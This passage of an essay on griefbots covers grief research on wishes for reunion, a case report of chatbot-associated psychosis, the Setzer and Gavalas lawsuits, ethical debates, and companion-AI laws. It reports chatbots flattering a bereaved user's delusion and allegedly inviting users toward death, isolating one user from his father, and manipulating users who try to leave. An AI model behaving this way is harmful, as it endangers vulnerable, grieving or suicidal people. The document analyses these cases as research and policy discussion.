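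Six in 20 can't be used to estimate how common the wish is, because Jones and colleagues advertised for people who had been preoccupied with the suicide and chose participants to be varied rather than representative. Sixteen of the participants were women, and someone whose grandfather died of pneumonia at 90 may feel very differently from them. The interviews are more useful for showing what the wish is like and how it can coexist with strong reasons to live.

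### Some day, or now

Many mourners hope to see the dead person again and are better off for it. Hewson's review found that mourners who give a spiritual meaning to sensing the dead usually take comfort from it. Religion can also give people a reason to stay alive. When Szanto and colleagues asked their patients what deterred them from suicide, 34 named religion, though more named their children or their family as a whole.

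This evidence is partly indirect. A widower may sense his wife's presence without expecting to meet her again, and religion offers much besides an afterlife, including community and a teaching that forbids suicide. Still, the evidence makes it implausible that the hope of reunion is dangerous in itself. If it were, what clergy say at funerals would put a large share of the world's mourners at risk.

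The wish for reunion becomes a concern when it gives the mourner a reason to die sooner. An 80-year-old widow may be sure she will see her husband again and still have bought tulip bulbs for next spring. She expects to join him whenever she happens to die and feels no need to bring that about. Another widow with the same belief may have begun to think of each day as a delay, and for her the reunion has become a plan or is close to becoming one. A friend or therapist could tell the difference by asking a widow whether she has thought about doing anything to be with her husband sooner.

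Some mourners may rule out suicide but stop looking after themselves because they wouldn't mind dying. In the American study, a third of the people who had neglected themselves in this way named religion as a deterrent to suicide, compared with one of the 13 who had attempted it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the researchers' suspicion that some believers hasten death by less direct means. Asking these mourners only whether they intend to kill themselves would miss the danger.

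A griefbot's lines about an afterlife range just as widely. "We'll see each other again one day, but first tell me about the baby" leaves the date open and turns the user back to her family. An invitation to come tonight sets a date and draws her away from them, and no maker would defend it. "I'm waiting for you" is harder to judge, because the widow with the tulip bulbs may find it tender, while the other widow may read it as a reproach for taking so long. The model produces the same words for both and may have no information about which of them is reading.

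How often reunion comes up could also matter, though no study has tested this. A priest may mention it at the funeral and on the anniversary, but a griefbot could bring it up every evening, and each mention would give a person in pain another occasion to wonder why she should wait to die.

### A woman looking for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is the clinical report closest to a griefbot case. It describes a 26-year-old medical professional, called Ms. A, whose brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant. She had never had psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality.

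She began using GPT-4o after being on call and going 36 hours without sleep. She asked it some mundane questions, but also whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was supposed to find. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy".

ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online, and told her that emerging "digital resurrection tools" would let her build an AI that sounded like him. As she became more convinced, it told her that she wasn't crazy and that a door was waiting for her to knock again. A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother.

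Her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again came to believe she was in contact with her brother, and spent three more days in hospital.

For Ms. A, reunion meant that her brother would come back to her through a machine, so her case was not a reunion narrative as defined here. The case report mentions no suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot never suggested that she should die or spoke as her brother. In terms of the cognitive-behavioural model, though, the chatbot supported the most harmful belief a mourner can hold, that the separation might be reversible. Ms. A knew from her studies and her job how language models work, so knowing that one is talking to a program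 does not reliably protect someone who has been awake for two nights.

Pierre and colleagues give arguments for and against the chatbot having contributed to the woman's delusions. It may have been incidental, since people have long had delusions about the technology around them, and her second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which had by then moved to a newer model that she found much harder to manipulate. But unlike a chatbot, a television does not respond to a patient who believes it is sending messages. After reading her chat logs, Pierre and colleagues concluded that the chatbot clearly helped her first delusions to form. They point to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user, and to her long immersion in the conversation.

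Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University psychiatrist who was not involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. In a published letter replying to the report, Jutla blamed individual products less than the way the industry presents "AI" as a category. If people came to ChatGPT expecting a text generator, fewer might ask it to find someone who has died.

### Sewell Setzer III

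Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a Character.ai chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.ai, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders back. According to the complaint, the character asked him in their last exchange to "come home" to her and encouraged him when he suggested doing so at once.

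Those words don't mention death, and a girlfriend might send them to a boy who was late getting home. Their meaning to Setzer depended on the months of conversation before them, which is why his family's lawyers and the companies could interpret the same messages so differently.

The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the claims go ahead. Futurism reports that she found the companies had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by an organisation on Garcia's side, called the decision historic. It described the core issue as whether the language model is a defective product that foreseeably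 harms young people.

At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would offer a remedy if they were. Conway did not decide whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, and no court will now do so in this case because it was settled without a trial. In January 2026 Google and Character.ai settled several suits by families, according to Fortune (2026), with no admission of liability in the filings. TechYes' *Google gemini ai wrongful death lawsuit* (2026) lists the suit over the *Game of Thrones* chatbot among those Google settled.

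### Jonathan Gavalas

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in California on 4 March 2026, alleging wrongful death and a defective product. It was the first such suit over Google's own chatbot, Gemini, according to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, though OpenAI already faced several similar suits.

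Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) recounts from the complaint that Gavalas first used Gemini for ordinary things such as help with writing. His father says that after an upgrade in August 2025, the chatbot called itself Xia, claimed to be a conscious superintelligence, and became Gavalas's "wife", according to the summary in AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. He says that at the end of September it sent Gavalas on armed missions near Miami International Airport. O'Brien (2026) reported the allegation that one of these missions was to stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses.

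According to the complaint, after the missions failed, the chatbot began talking about Gavalas's death. It called this "transference", in which his consciousness would leave his body and join the chatbot, and it started a countdown. Gavalas told it that he was terrified of dying. According to the news extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026), it answered that he was "choosing to arrive" and that the first thing he felt would be its embrace.

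If these extracts are accurate and complete, they are much less ambiguous than "come home." Unlike a hope of meeting some day, the chatbot's messages named death as the step to take, set a time for it, and answered his fear with a promise.

Google expressed its condolences and said that it had not designed Gemini to encourage violence or self-harm. It also said that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. His father says that the account triggered 38 warnings about sensitive content and that nobody intervened. Both accounts may be true, because a system can show a hotline number and then continue the story. A later message in the voice of a beloved character may undo the effect of the referral.

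Google has since invoked the First Amendment too. MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the plaintiffs in a suicide case over Gemini, evidently this one, replied that the chatbot's outputs "are not speech at all". That filing is the latest publicly reported step. No ruling, trial or settlement had been reported by early December 2026, and the case still appears to be pending.

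### What grief research can and cannot add

No one has reported that Setzer or Gavalas was mourning a dead person. Each allegedly wanted to join a character who had never been alive. "Reunion" is a loose word for that, since they had never been together. The table compares Setzer and Gavalas with the people in the other studies.

| | Whom the person wanted to reach | Was dying the way to do it? | Where the idea came from |
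|---|---|---|---|
| Six mourners interviewed by Jones and colleagues | A relative or friend who had died by suicide | Yes | Themselves |
| Ms. A | Her dead brother | No | Herself at first, with encouragement from ChatGPT |
| Sewell Setzer III | A fictional character | Yes, according to his mother | Disputed |
| Jonathan Gavalas | A character that called itself conscious | Yes, according to his father | The chatbot, according to his father |

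Bereavement research shows that longing to be with someone can become a motive for suicide in people who have no delusions and have never spoken to a chatbot, so the families' account is psychologically plausible. It also shows that the motive doesn't require a firm belief in reunion. Setzer need not have been certain that he would wake up beside the character. Like the woman who had lost her sister, he may only have needed to imagine that being with the character was better than being alive.

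Research on what deters people from suicide suggests that a chatbot could also do harm by turning users against those close to them. Szanto and colleagues' patients most often named family as what kept them from suicide, and the people Jones and colleagues interviewed thought of those they would leave behind. Gavalas's lawyers claim, according to TechYes, that Gemini identified his father as a federal agent. If that is right, the chatbot offered him somewhere to go and also turned him against one of the people most likely to have held him back. A companion may do similar harm less dramatically when it encourages a user to feel that nobody else understands them.

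Unlike a dead relative, a chatbot character can invite the user to join it in death. It can make new promises, call the user every night, answer objections as they arise, and express disappointment. A mourner's picture of a dead sister also includes what she would really have wanted, which was usually for the mourner to live, while a fictional character has no such history to limit what it says. Studies of mourners include nothing like these repeated invitations, so the 3.7% in the German survey can't serve as a baseline for users of companion AIs.

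Studies of religious comfort apply even less well to the chatbot cases. A widow who expects to meet her husband in heaven usually shares that belief with other people, and it comes with rules about how one may get there. The "transference" in the Gavalas complaint had no such community or rules, and Gavalas apparently had nobody to discuss it with except the chatbot that proposed it.

### What reports and complaints can establish about cause

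The chat logs in this case report show that a chatbot can encourage a sleepless, bereaved woman to believe that her brother is within reach, which one could reasonably have doubted before 2025. They record what the chatbot wrote at the time, so the evidence doesn't depend on her memory. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes this as probably the first such case in a peer-reviewed journal and notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis.

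It is harder to say whether the chatbot caused the illness. Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient sometimes stop it, see whether the symptoms go away, and watch what happens if the patient takes it again. Ms. A's delusions followed a similar pattern, going away in hospital and returning after she resumed using ChatGPT, but her sleep, stimulant and antipsychotic changed along with her ChatGPT use. Lack of sleep and stimulants can each bring on mania or psychosis, and both were present each time she became delusional.

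A complaint is weaker evidence than a case report in that the plaintiff's lawyers write it to win and pick the worst lines from what may be thousands of pages. Google's reply about crisis referrals is also selective. But a complaint can lead to stronger evidence, because if the lawsuit continues, a court can force the company to hand over complete logs and internal records, and witnesses can face questions under oath. None of this happens in public if the parties settle. Outsiders can learn almost nothing about cause from a settlement, because a company may pay to avoid a trial that it expects to win.

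Suicide rarely has a sole cause, so asking whether the chatbot was the only one also isn't very informative. A man who is already delusional for reasons unrelated to Gemini may still be alive a year later if he is never told that death is an arrival. In that case the chatbot's replies would have made the difference, even though most people who read the same words would have closed the app. He might also have died in the same week with no chatbot at all, in which case the logs would record a decline that the replies didn't cause.

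Full logs could narrow this down by showing who first brought up dying as a way of being together, whether the user had been suicidal before that, and what he wrote in the hours after each reply. If he mentions death only in passing for weeks and becomes much more specific each time the character welcomes the idea, that is reasonable evidence of influence. If he arrives with a date in mind and the character repeats his phrases, the chatbot failed to help him but probably didn't give him the idea.

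Even complete chat logs from people who died would leave out the people who lived. Families may go to a lawyer if they find an alarming conversation, but they have no reason to if they find a kind one. One widower in the study by Xygkou and colleagues believed that his Replika had saved his life. Like the complaints, his account is sincere and detailed, but neither can establish cause because no one can check what would have happened without the chatbot.

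With consent from users or their relatives, researchers could compare the chat logs of people who attempted suicide with those of people who told a companion AI that they wanted to die but made no attempt. Raters who didn't know the outcomes would mark every reply that presented death as a way to be with someone. If such replies were much more common in the first group, among users who had been equally suicidal beforehand, that would support the families' claim in a way no single complaint can. Attempts are far more frequent than deaths, so the study might find enough participants through hospital emergency departments.

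## Ethical arguments over deception, dependence and consent

Until researchers compare chat logs in that way, the people who make, use and regulate griefbots have to decide what is acceptable without knowing how much harm the bots do. Philosophers have raised three main objections to griefbots: they deceive mourners, make them dependent on a company, and involve people who never agreed to take part. Research could test the factual claims in each objection but can't settle the moral ones.

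### Do griefbots deceive mourners?

The deception argument has three premises:

1. A griefbot replies as though the dead person were present (empirical).
2. Mourners who use one come to treat the dead person as present (empirical).
3. It is wrong to lead a mourner into doing so (moral).

Most of the dispute is about how mourners respond to griefbots, because anyone can check how a griefbot replies by reading its messages. In *Chatbots of the dead*, Kurzweil and Story quote the philosopher Patrick Stokes, who fears that people may get so used to simulations that they "accept and treat them as if they're the dead themselves".

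Krueger and Osler, in *Communing with the dead online*, doubt that most people will do this. They argue that a chatbot offers only "thin reciprocity", because a user can tell it about her day but it has no day of its own to share, which she knows and feels. They also defend fictionalism about griefbots, the view that users knowingly play a game of make-believe. Their example is Eugenia Kuyda, who built a chatbot from the messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko after he died in a traffic accident, and later founded Replika. In their account, Kuyda isn't fooled and talks to the chatbot *as if* Mazurenko were there, much as Carol talks to Joseph in her head.

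The point about thin reciprocity was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Buben (2025) warns in *Digital Replacement of the Dead* that newer systems may get better at seeming to have a life outside the conversation. The hypothetical widow's griefbot already seems to have one when it describes its afternoon in the garden. Fictionalism doesn't depend on griefbots being limited in this way, since an audience can find a play completely convincing and still know it is a play.

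Kurzweil and Story develop this comparison by likening a griefbot to an improvising actor who has studied a character sketch, and its user to an audience member who helps decide what happens in a participatory theatre performance. Amy Kurzweil's father, Ray, made such a character by feeding the letters, journals and lecture notes of his father, Fredric, to a program that answered questions only with sentences Fredric had written. Amy, who was born after Fredric died, could then simulate a conversation with him.

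Kurzweil and Story also reinterpret a famous anecdote about ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. When his secretary asked for time alone with it, ELIZA's inventor concluded that she believed the machine had a mind. Kurzweil and Story think she was more likely role-playing therapy, which the program's format encouraged. Her request fits both explanations, so it doesn't show what she believed.

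### What users do and what they should do

Hatherley and colleagues distinguish descriptive fictionalism, the claim that users *do* treat the conversation as make-believe, from prescriptive fictionalism, the claim that they *should*. Evidence that users lose track of the pretence would count against the descriptive claim but not the prescriptive one, which would then matter more.

The accounts they collect give the descriptive claim some support. Joshua Barbeau said of his simulated fiancée, "Intellectually, I know it's not really Jessica", and added that emotions are not intellectual. Christi Angel knew she was using an AI system but felt she was talking to her partner, Cameroun. The journalist David Kushner cried while listening to a simulation of his 92-year-old mother.

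Kushner's tears are the easiest to explain. His mother was still alive when he made the simulation, so he can't have been deceived about whether she was dead, and people cry at films without believing them. Philosophers use the term "alief" for an automatic reaction that conflicts with what someone believes, such as fear on a glass floor they know is safe. Barbeau's feelings may have been like this too.

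Angel's case is harder for fictionalism to explain. If she had experienced the conversation only as a play, she could have dismissed the message about hell as a bad line, but it distressed her greatly. Rebecca Nolan's case is harder still. While she was building a chatbot of her late father, she learned that her mother was dying, and part of her thought that if the chatbot worked, she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well. Such a hope extends beyond any conversation with the chatbot and could affect how someone says goodbye. Buben also quotes a user in China who denied treating an avatar as a digital person and said, "I truly regard it as a mother".

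Journalists picked these few people because they were interesting, so their cases can't show how many users lose the fictional frame, the shared understanding that a conversation is make-believe. They do show that asking "Do you know this is an AI?" is a poor test, since all of them could probably have answered correctly. A more revealing question would be whether a mourner acts differently when the app is closed, for example by keeping a dead husband's phone contract because he might need it.

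People who know that a simulation is make-believe may still be harmed by it. In *The Ethics of 'Deathbots'*, Lindemann (2022) imagines messaging a simulation of her father whenever she would once have messaged him. She would know he was dead, but the replies would make it easy to pretend otherwise, and she might never adapt to living without him. This fits the cognitive-behavioural model of prolonged grief.

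Kurzweil and Story say people should not use griefbots as stand-ins or companions at all, a claim that is more useful as advice to designers. They suggest a griefbot that sometimes breaks character to ask how the user is feeling and how well the portrayal matches her memories. Another could discuss the dead person's papers as a museum curator would. Stokes has suggested programming in glitches to remind users that the bot is not the person who died. But some of Manning and colleagues' participants addressed even a third-person narrator as "grandma", and Ms. A had delusions despite ChatGPT's warnings. Reminders probably help users who are already steady more than those who are not.

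The theatre comparison also shows that make-believe doesn't excuse everything. At one performance of *Dionysus in 69*, a participatory play in New York, audience members rescued the character Pentheus by carrying the actor out of the building, even though they knew it was a play. That was harmless, but a reunion narrative invites the user to join the dead, which would mean actually dying.

Hatherley and colleagues also question the moral premise. They argue that an imagined conversation in therapy has to feel real to do any good, and that placebos can work even though they involve some deception. This is a good defence of a strong feeling of presence, which a patient can agree to beforehand, but a much weaker defence of a false belief that the dead person is coming back.

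Sometimes a griefbot plainly deceives someone. Buben describes a man named Yang in China who feared that news of his uncle's death would kill his frail grandmother, so he wanted an avatar that could convince her on video calls that her son was alive. Fictionalism can't justify this, because the grandmother doesn't know that anyone is pretending. One might still defend Yang by saying he was trying to spare her, but that raises the old question of whether to lie to the sick.

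### Can a mourner wrong the dead without being deceived?

Buben replies differently to the fictionalists, arguing that they have answered the wrong objection. He objects to replacement, by which he means using what the dead left behind to fill the roles they played, such as giving advice or being proud of someone. He doesn't claim that users forget who is dead, and a mourner can replace someone in this way while knowing that the griefbot is a program.

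Buben's clearest example of treating a dead person as an instrument is the artist Laurie Anderson, who has spent years writing with a chatbot based on her late husband, the musician Lou Reed. Anderson has said that she really doesn't think she is talking to him, and that three-quarters of what the chatbot produces is "completely idiotic and stupid". She also calls herself addicted to it. The underlying moral premise, which Stokes takes from Kant, is that people wrong the dead by treating them as a means to their own ends.

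No survey of users could refute that premise, but it is too broad if it implies that Anderson is doing something wrong. A widow who cooks from her husband's recipes or asks herself what he would have done about the roof is also using, for her own purposes, something he left. She can do that and still value him for himself, and people want their advice to outlive them. Anderson seems to be working with Reed's style because it was his.

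The objection that simulations treat the dead as replaceable is stronger when nobody involved cares about the person. Buben imagines a university that uses a dead professor's recorded lectures, without her consent, to have a simulation of her continue teaching because it is cheaper than hiring someone. The university treats her as interchangeable with anything that does her job.

### Dependence on a company that profits from it

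People manage their feelings with things around them, such as one playlist for relaxing and another for jogging, and a mourner can use a griefbot in the same way. Lindemann worries that if the griefbot works, the mourner may become dependent on it. She borrows an example from Krueger and Osler's earlier work, in which Stella tells a simulation of her grandmother Jean about her day every night. Stella comes to rely on the simulation for her bond with Jean. Because a company controls the simulation, she could lose part of that bond to a software update, which couldn't happen if she carried the bond within herself.

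An ethical objection requires three further claims. Two are the empirical claims that the company earns more the longer Stella depends on it and that it will design the product with this in mind. The third is the moral claim that it is wrong to profit by keeping someone in grief, which hardly anyone would deny. Krueger and Osler, who are otherwise hopeful about griefbots, agree that companies have a financial incentive to encourage addiction and sustain grief. They quote Lindemann: "providers profit from the ongoing grief of the bereaved".

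How much a griefbot company gains from continued use depends on how it charges. If it sells subscriptions or advertisements, it makes more money when a widow keeps using the service. If she pays once, as customers of Project December did, each extra conversation costs the company money, although it has little reason to keep the service running. The evidence about design comes from other products, such as the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues found manipulating users who tried to leave. Nobody has shown that griefbot companies do the same.

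The claim that mourners will become dependent on griefbots has the least support. Lindemann acknowledged in 2022 that there was no empirical evidence on how griefbots affect grief, and interview studies since then have recorded people's fear of dependence, not how often it occurs. She also thinks users may get used to a bot that always answers patiently and then be disappointed by people who don't, but she leaves this as a question for research.

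*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) uses one of its three fictional scenarios to show how the commercial incentive could work. Bianca is 35 and lost her grandmother Laura seven years ago. She is no longer grieving but misses her, so she uploads Laura's messages to an app called MaNana. She can't afford the €50 monthly fee and uses the free version, which has advertisements. One evening she calls the simulation while making carbonara from Laura's recipe, and it recommends ordering carbonara from a delivery service instead.

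Bianca is upset by the advertisement because her grandmother, Laura, would never have suggested it. But an advertisement that Laura might have endorsed would be more troubling, because Bianca wouldn't recognise it as one. If the simulation had recommended a brand of pasta in Laura's dialect, with her usual spelling mistakes, Bianca might have bought it. Even if Bianca weren't grieving, deluded or addicted, a company could exploit her trust in her grandmother.

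#### The case for emotional support

The philosophers Regina Fabry and Mark Alfano defend griefbots as "affective scaffolds", outside supports that help people manage their emotions. Krueger and Osler describe such support in more detail. When a woman comes home angry about a colleague's remark, her husband might take her side or suggest a kinder interpretation. When he dies, she loses this help just when she needs it most. A chatbot that talks as he did could restore some of it. One of Mazurenko's friends regularly vented about work to the simulation of him.

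On this view, dependence isn't bad in itself. People depend on friends, glasses and antidepressants, and support should be judged by whether it leaves them better able to live. Its proponents don't think the support is safe under all conditions. In Medical Xpress' *AI immortality* (2024), Fabry recommends automatic guardrails to detect when a bereaved person is becoming too dependent, and supervision by a grief counsellor or therapist.

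A griefbot can be a scaffold whether its effect is good or bad. *A pessimistic approach to griefbots* (2025) accepts that griefbots are affective scaffolds but reaches the opposite conclusion. It combines the idea with what it calls the Freudian view of successful grief and a theory of how the brain predicts events. A mourner's brain presumably has to stop predicting that the dead person will answer, and a griefbot that answers would interfere with this. The mechanism is plausible, but the older theory that mourners must let go has little support.

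Campbell, Liu and Nyholm (2025), in *Can chatbots preserve our relationships with the dead?*, take a middle position. They argue that talking to a griefbot can't truly continue the relationship with the dead person, though it might support a continuing bond, and that in itself it can't benefit anyone as much as a healthy, close relationship with another human. For a particular mourner, though, the relevant comparison is with what she would do without the griefbot. At two in the morning, she may have nobody to talk to, or she may have a sister she would call.

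#### Are the critics patronising?

Hatherley and colleagues say the strongest warnings about delusion treat mourners as unable to tell fiction from reality, a view they call infantilising and empirically unsupported. They cite a 2025 paper on "affective paternalism", in which the philosopher Podosky argued against restricting griefbots, and the study by Xygkou and colleagues. That small interview study is weak support for a claim about mourners in general.

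The charge is fair against anyone who assumes that most users are deluded. It has much less force against the dependence argument, because even a sensible adult can find it hard to leave an app that a company has designed to keep people using it. In interviews for *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, members of the public weighed comfort and the chance to address regrets against risks that included dependency.

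It also matters whom a restriction would limit. A rule against advertisements in a dead grandmother's voice would limit the company without depriving Bianca of anything she wanted. Requiring a therapist's approval before she could use a griefbot would limit Bianca herself, so it would need much better evidence of harm. Lindemann's proposal to classify griefbots as medical devices comes close to the second rule, and Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska consider it too restrictive. They also consider it too narrow, because it is aimed at griefbots that help people process grief, and Bianca's isn't one of those.

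Hatherley and colleagues compare griefbots to prescription drugs, which doctors still use although drug companies can profit from dependence. But doctors accept that risk because trials have shown that the drugs work and because regulators can restrict them. Nobody has yet shown such a benefit for griefbots. The paper that Hatherley and colleagues cite on drug companies' incentives is about the opioid epidemic, so it offers little reassurance about dependence.

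### The consent of the dead

Both the people a griefbot imitates and the people it contacts might refuse to take part. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska wrote their scenarios to show that one group's consent does not replace the other's. All three products are invented, but they were technically possible and legal when the paper appeared.

| Product | Did the dead person agree? | Did the user agree? | What goes wrong |
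|---|---|---|---|
| MaNana | No. Laura died before such services were widely known | Yes, Bianca signed up | The simulation advertises to her, and she can close her account but not delete it |
| Paren't | Yes. Anna, who was dying, trained it herself | Her son Sam is eight, and his parents decided for him | It corrects Sam when he uses the past tense, then describes meeting him in person |
| Stay | Yes. Henry made it secretly in palliative care | No. His adult children, Rebecca and Simon, learned of it by email after the funeral | It keeps contacting Simon, and the company refuses to switch it off |

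The argument about the dead depends on the premise that a person can be wronged after death. Philosophers disagree about this, because it is unclear who suffers the wrong if the person no longer exists. Considering people's interests while they are alive avoids part of the problem. Someone who writes a will cares about what happens after they die, and would have reason to object while alive if others planned to ignore the will.

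Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, two philosophers of information, compare a person's digital traces to human remains, which museums have to treat with respect. They would ban simulations of relatives and friends. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska share the concern but think such a ban isn't feasible, partly because a company can't easily verify what a dead person agreed to. They suggest that the app ask whoever uploads the data whether they ever discussed with the dead person how that person wanted to be remembered. The question might make some users think, but it wouldn't stop someone who didn't care.

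They also describe a 2023 OpenAI policy that required a chatbot simulating a private individual to have either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody". A label tells Bianca what she is talking to, but only the consent requirement protects Laura if she would have hated the idea.

Even explicit consent covers less than it seems to. Buben asks how long it lasts and which uses a dying person could have foreseen. He adds that punching someone in the face may be wrong even if they have given him permission. Michael Bommer, who helped make a simulation of himself for his family, agreed to something fairly definite, but he can hardly have agreed to whatever a much more capable model might do with the same material in twenty years.

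But a dead person's refusal shouldn't always be decisive. Hatherley and colleagues mention leaving out an abusive parent's hostile language so that a patient can work towards forgiveness, while Kurzweil and Story suggest that a therapy session could portray such a parent at their angriest. The parent might well have objected to both. However, the patient witnessed the parent's behaviour, the messages were addressed to her, and an abuser has a weak claim to control how she comes to terms with both in private.

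### The consent of the living

Few people would dispute that a bereaved person has the right to refuse messages written in a dead relative's voice. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose a principle of mutual consent, under which a company would need agreement from both the person it simulates and each intended user before making contact. The psychologist Elaine Kasket has described contact without such consent as being stalked by the dead.

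Their Stay scenario shows that consent must also be easy to withdraw. Simon wants to grieve in his own way and never opens the link, so the company sends him more reminders, including emails from the simulation. Rebecca opens it and is surprised to find it comforting, but the daily conversations eventually exhaust her. She feels guilty about stopping because her father, Henry, wanted this for her and her children. When she asks the company to deactivate the simulation, it refuses because Henry paid for twenty years in advance.

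Henry's wishes count for less than his children's. By making the simulation, he gave them permission to use it, but he couldn't oblige them to, any more than a father who leaves his diaries can oblige his son to read them. How much distress contact with the simulation would cause is an empirical question, and the answer would vary between people, but Simon has a right to refuse it either way.

Children can't consent in the way adults can. In the Paren't scenario both parents mean well, and Sam's father thinks the app is helping. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska cite a study in which even young children believed that the mind survives the death of the body. A child like Sam may therefore take the promise of meeting his mother literally. That promise is a reunion narrative even if nobody at the company intended one. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend restricting such services to adults.

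#### The chatbots of Sewell Setzer III

Several months after Sewell Setzer III died, his mother, Megan Garcia, discovered chatbots of him on Character.ai, the platform where he had talked to a *Game of Thrones* character. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), her lawyer, Meetali Jain, recalls logging in and finding several that any user could talk to. Jain described the voice as "eerily similar".

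Jain asked one of them how it felt about his family missing him. By her account, it answered that it missed them too but thought it could help more people "in this consciousness".

Garcia had not asked for a simulation of her son, and there is no sign that he ever agreed to one. Whoever made the chatbots also put them where a grieving friend or classmate could come across them. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that simulations of private people never appear in public online spaces, and this case is a strong argument for that rule.

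The reply Jain recalls would be objectionable even if the whole family had consented. It presented a boy who had died by suicide as still conscious, at peace with his absence and doing something useful on the platform. A suicidal teenager who read it might conclude that death leads to something worthwhile, and consent from the dead and their relatives would not protect that teenager.

### May an AI affirm a belief about the dead?

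The literature on griefbots contains little about religious belief, and fictionalism is an awkward fit for believers. A Christian widow may be certain that her husband exists and is with God, so for her only his presence in the app is make-believe. As Krueger and Osler note, people can believe that the dead continue to exist in another realm and still find them inaccessible in this one. A reminder telling her that he no longer existed would contradict her faith, but one telling her that the program had no contact with him would not.

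Suppose a widow tells an ordinary chatbot, which isn't imitating anyone, that her husband is in heaven. It could agree, tell her there is no evidence for this, or accept the belief as hers and ask what it means to her. Correcting her would be unkind and presumptuous, since she didn't ask and software can't settle the question. Agreeing seems kinder, but a chatbot that agreed with everyone would also agree with a neighbour who believes the dead are simply gone, and so would be flattering both women rather than respecting them.

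The third response doesn't have to be cold. A hospital chaplain can talk and pray with a patient of another faith without professing it. A chatbot can likewise use the widow's own words, help her find a psalm for the anniversary, or ask what her husband hoped for. A disclaimer every time she mentions heaven would be unnecessary and disrespectful. If she sincerely asks whether it knows where he is, it should say no.

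A griefbot should be designed with more care because it speaks as the dead person. If it writes "I'm with God now", it affirms the mourner's belief with what looks like testimony from the one person who would know. As in Angel's case, though, the program's answer is only a guess.

Some users will want more than a chatbot that respects their beliefs. Kurzweil and Story suggest a chatbot that speaks as a spiritual medium, to convey both the separation of death and a sense of mysticism. They also mention traditions that include the dead, such as the Mexican Day of the Dead and the household shrines of Japanese Buddhism. An adult who knows what the program is could reasonably choose such a ritual, preferably one that people from her own tradition helped design. But those customs involve set dates, a particular place or other people, and an app that offers contact at any hour has none of these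 unless someone adds them.

A chatbot should respect a user's belief in an afterlife but not help her act on it by dying. If a widow writes that she wants to join her husband this week, the chatbot shouldn't debate the afterlife with her or promise that he is waiting. It can leave her faith alone and respond to the risk of suicide. Her religion may give her a reason to stay alive, but the chatbot should let her bring that up, because a warning about damnation from a machine could frighten her without making her safer.

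## Safeguards and the evidence on whether they work

New York, California and China now require the makers of companion AIs to look for signs that a user is at risk of suicide. Legislators had little research to go on, because hardly anyone has tested these safeguards on people who are grieving or suicidal.

### What the law requires

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. According to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, it covers AI systems that hold sustained, personal conversations simulating a human relationship. California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It doesn't mention simulations of the dead, but a griefbot that a widow talks to every night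 seems to fit the definition.

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 published a full translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, which comes close to describing a griefbot. Work assistants and question-answering services are exempt only if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

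| | New York | California (SB 243) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that the user is talking to an AI | At the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and every three hours | For adults, only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human. For known minors, always, and again every three hours | Always, with a pop-up or similar warning if the user seems too dependent |
| Suicide | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal expressions, and refer the user to a crisis service | Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content, and refer the user to a crisis service | Produce nothing that encourages, glamorises or hints at suicide. In an emergency, intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact |
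| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Regulators can suspend the service and fine the company up to 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000) |

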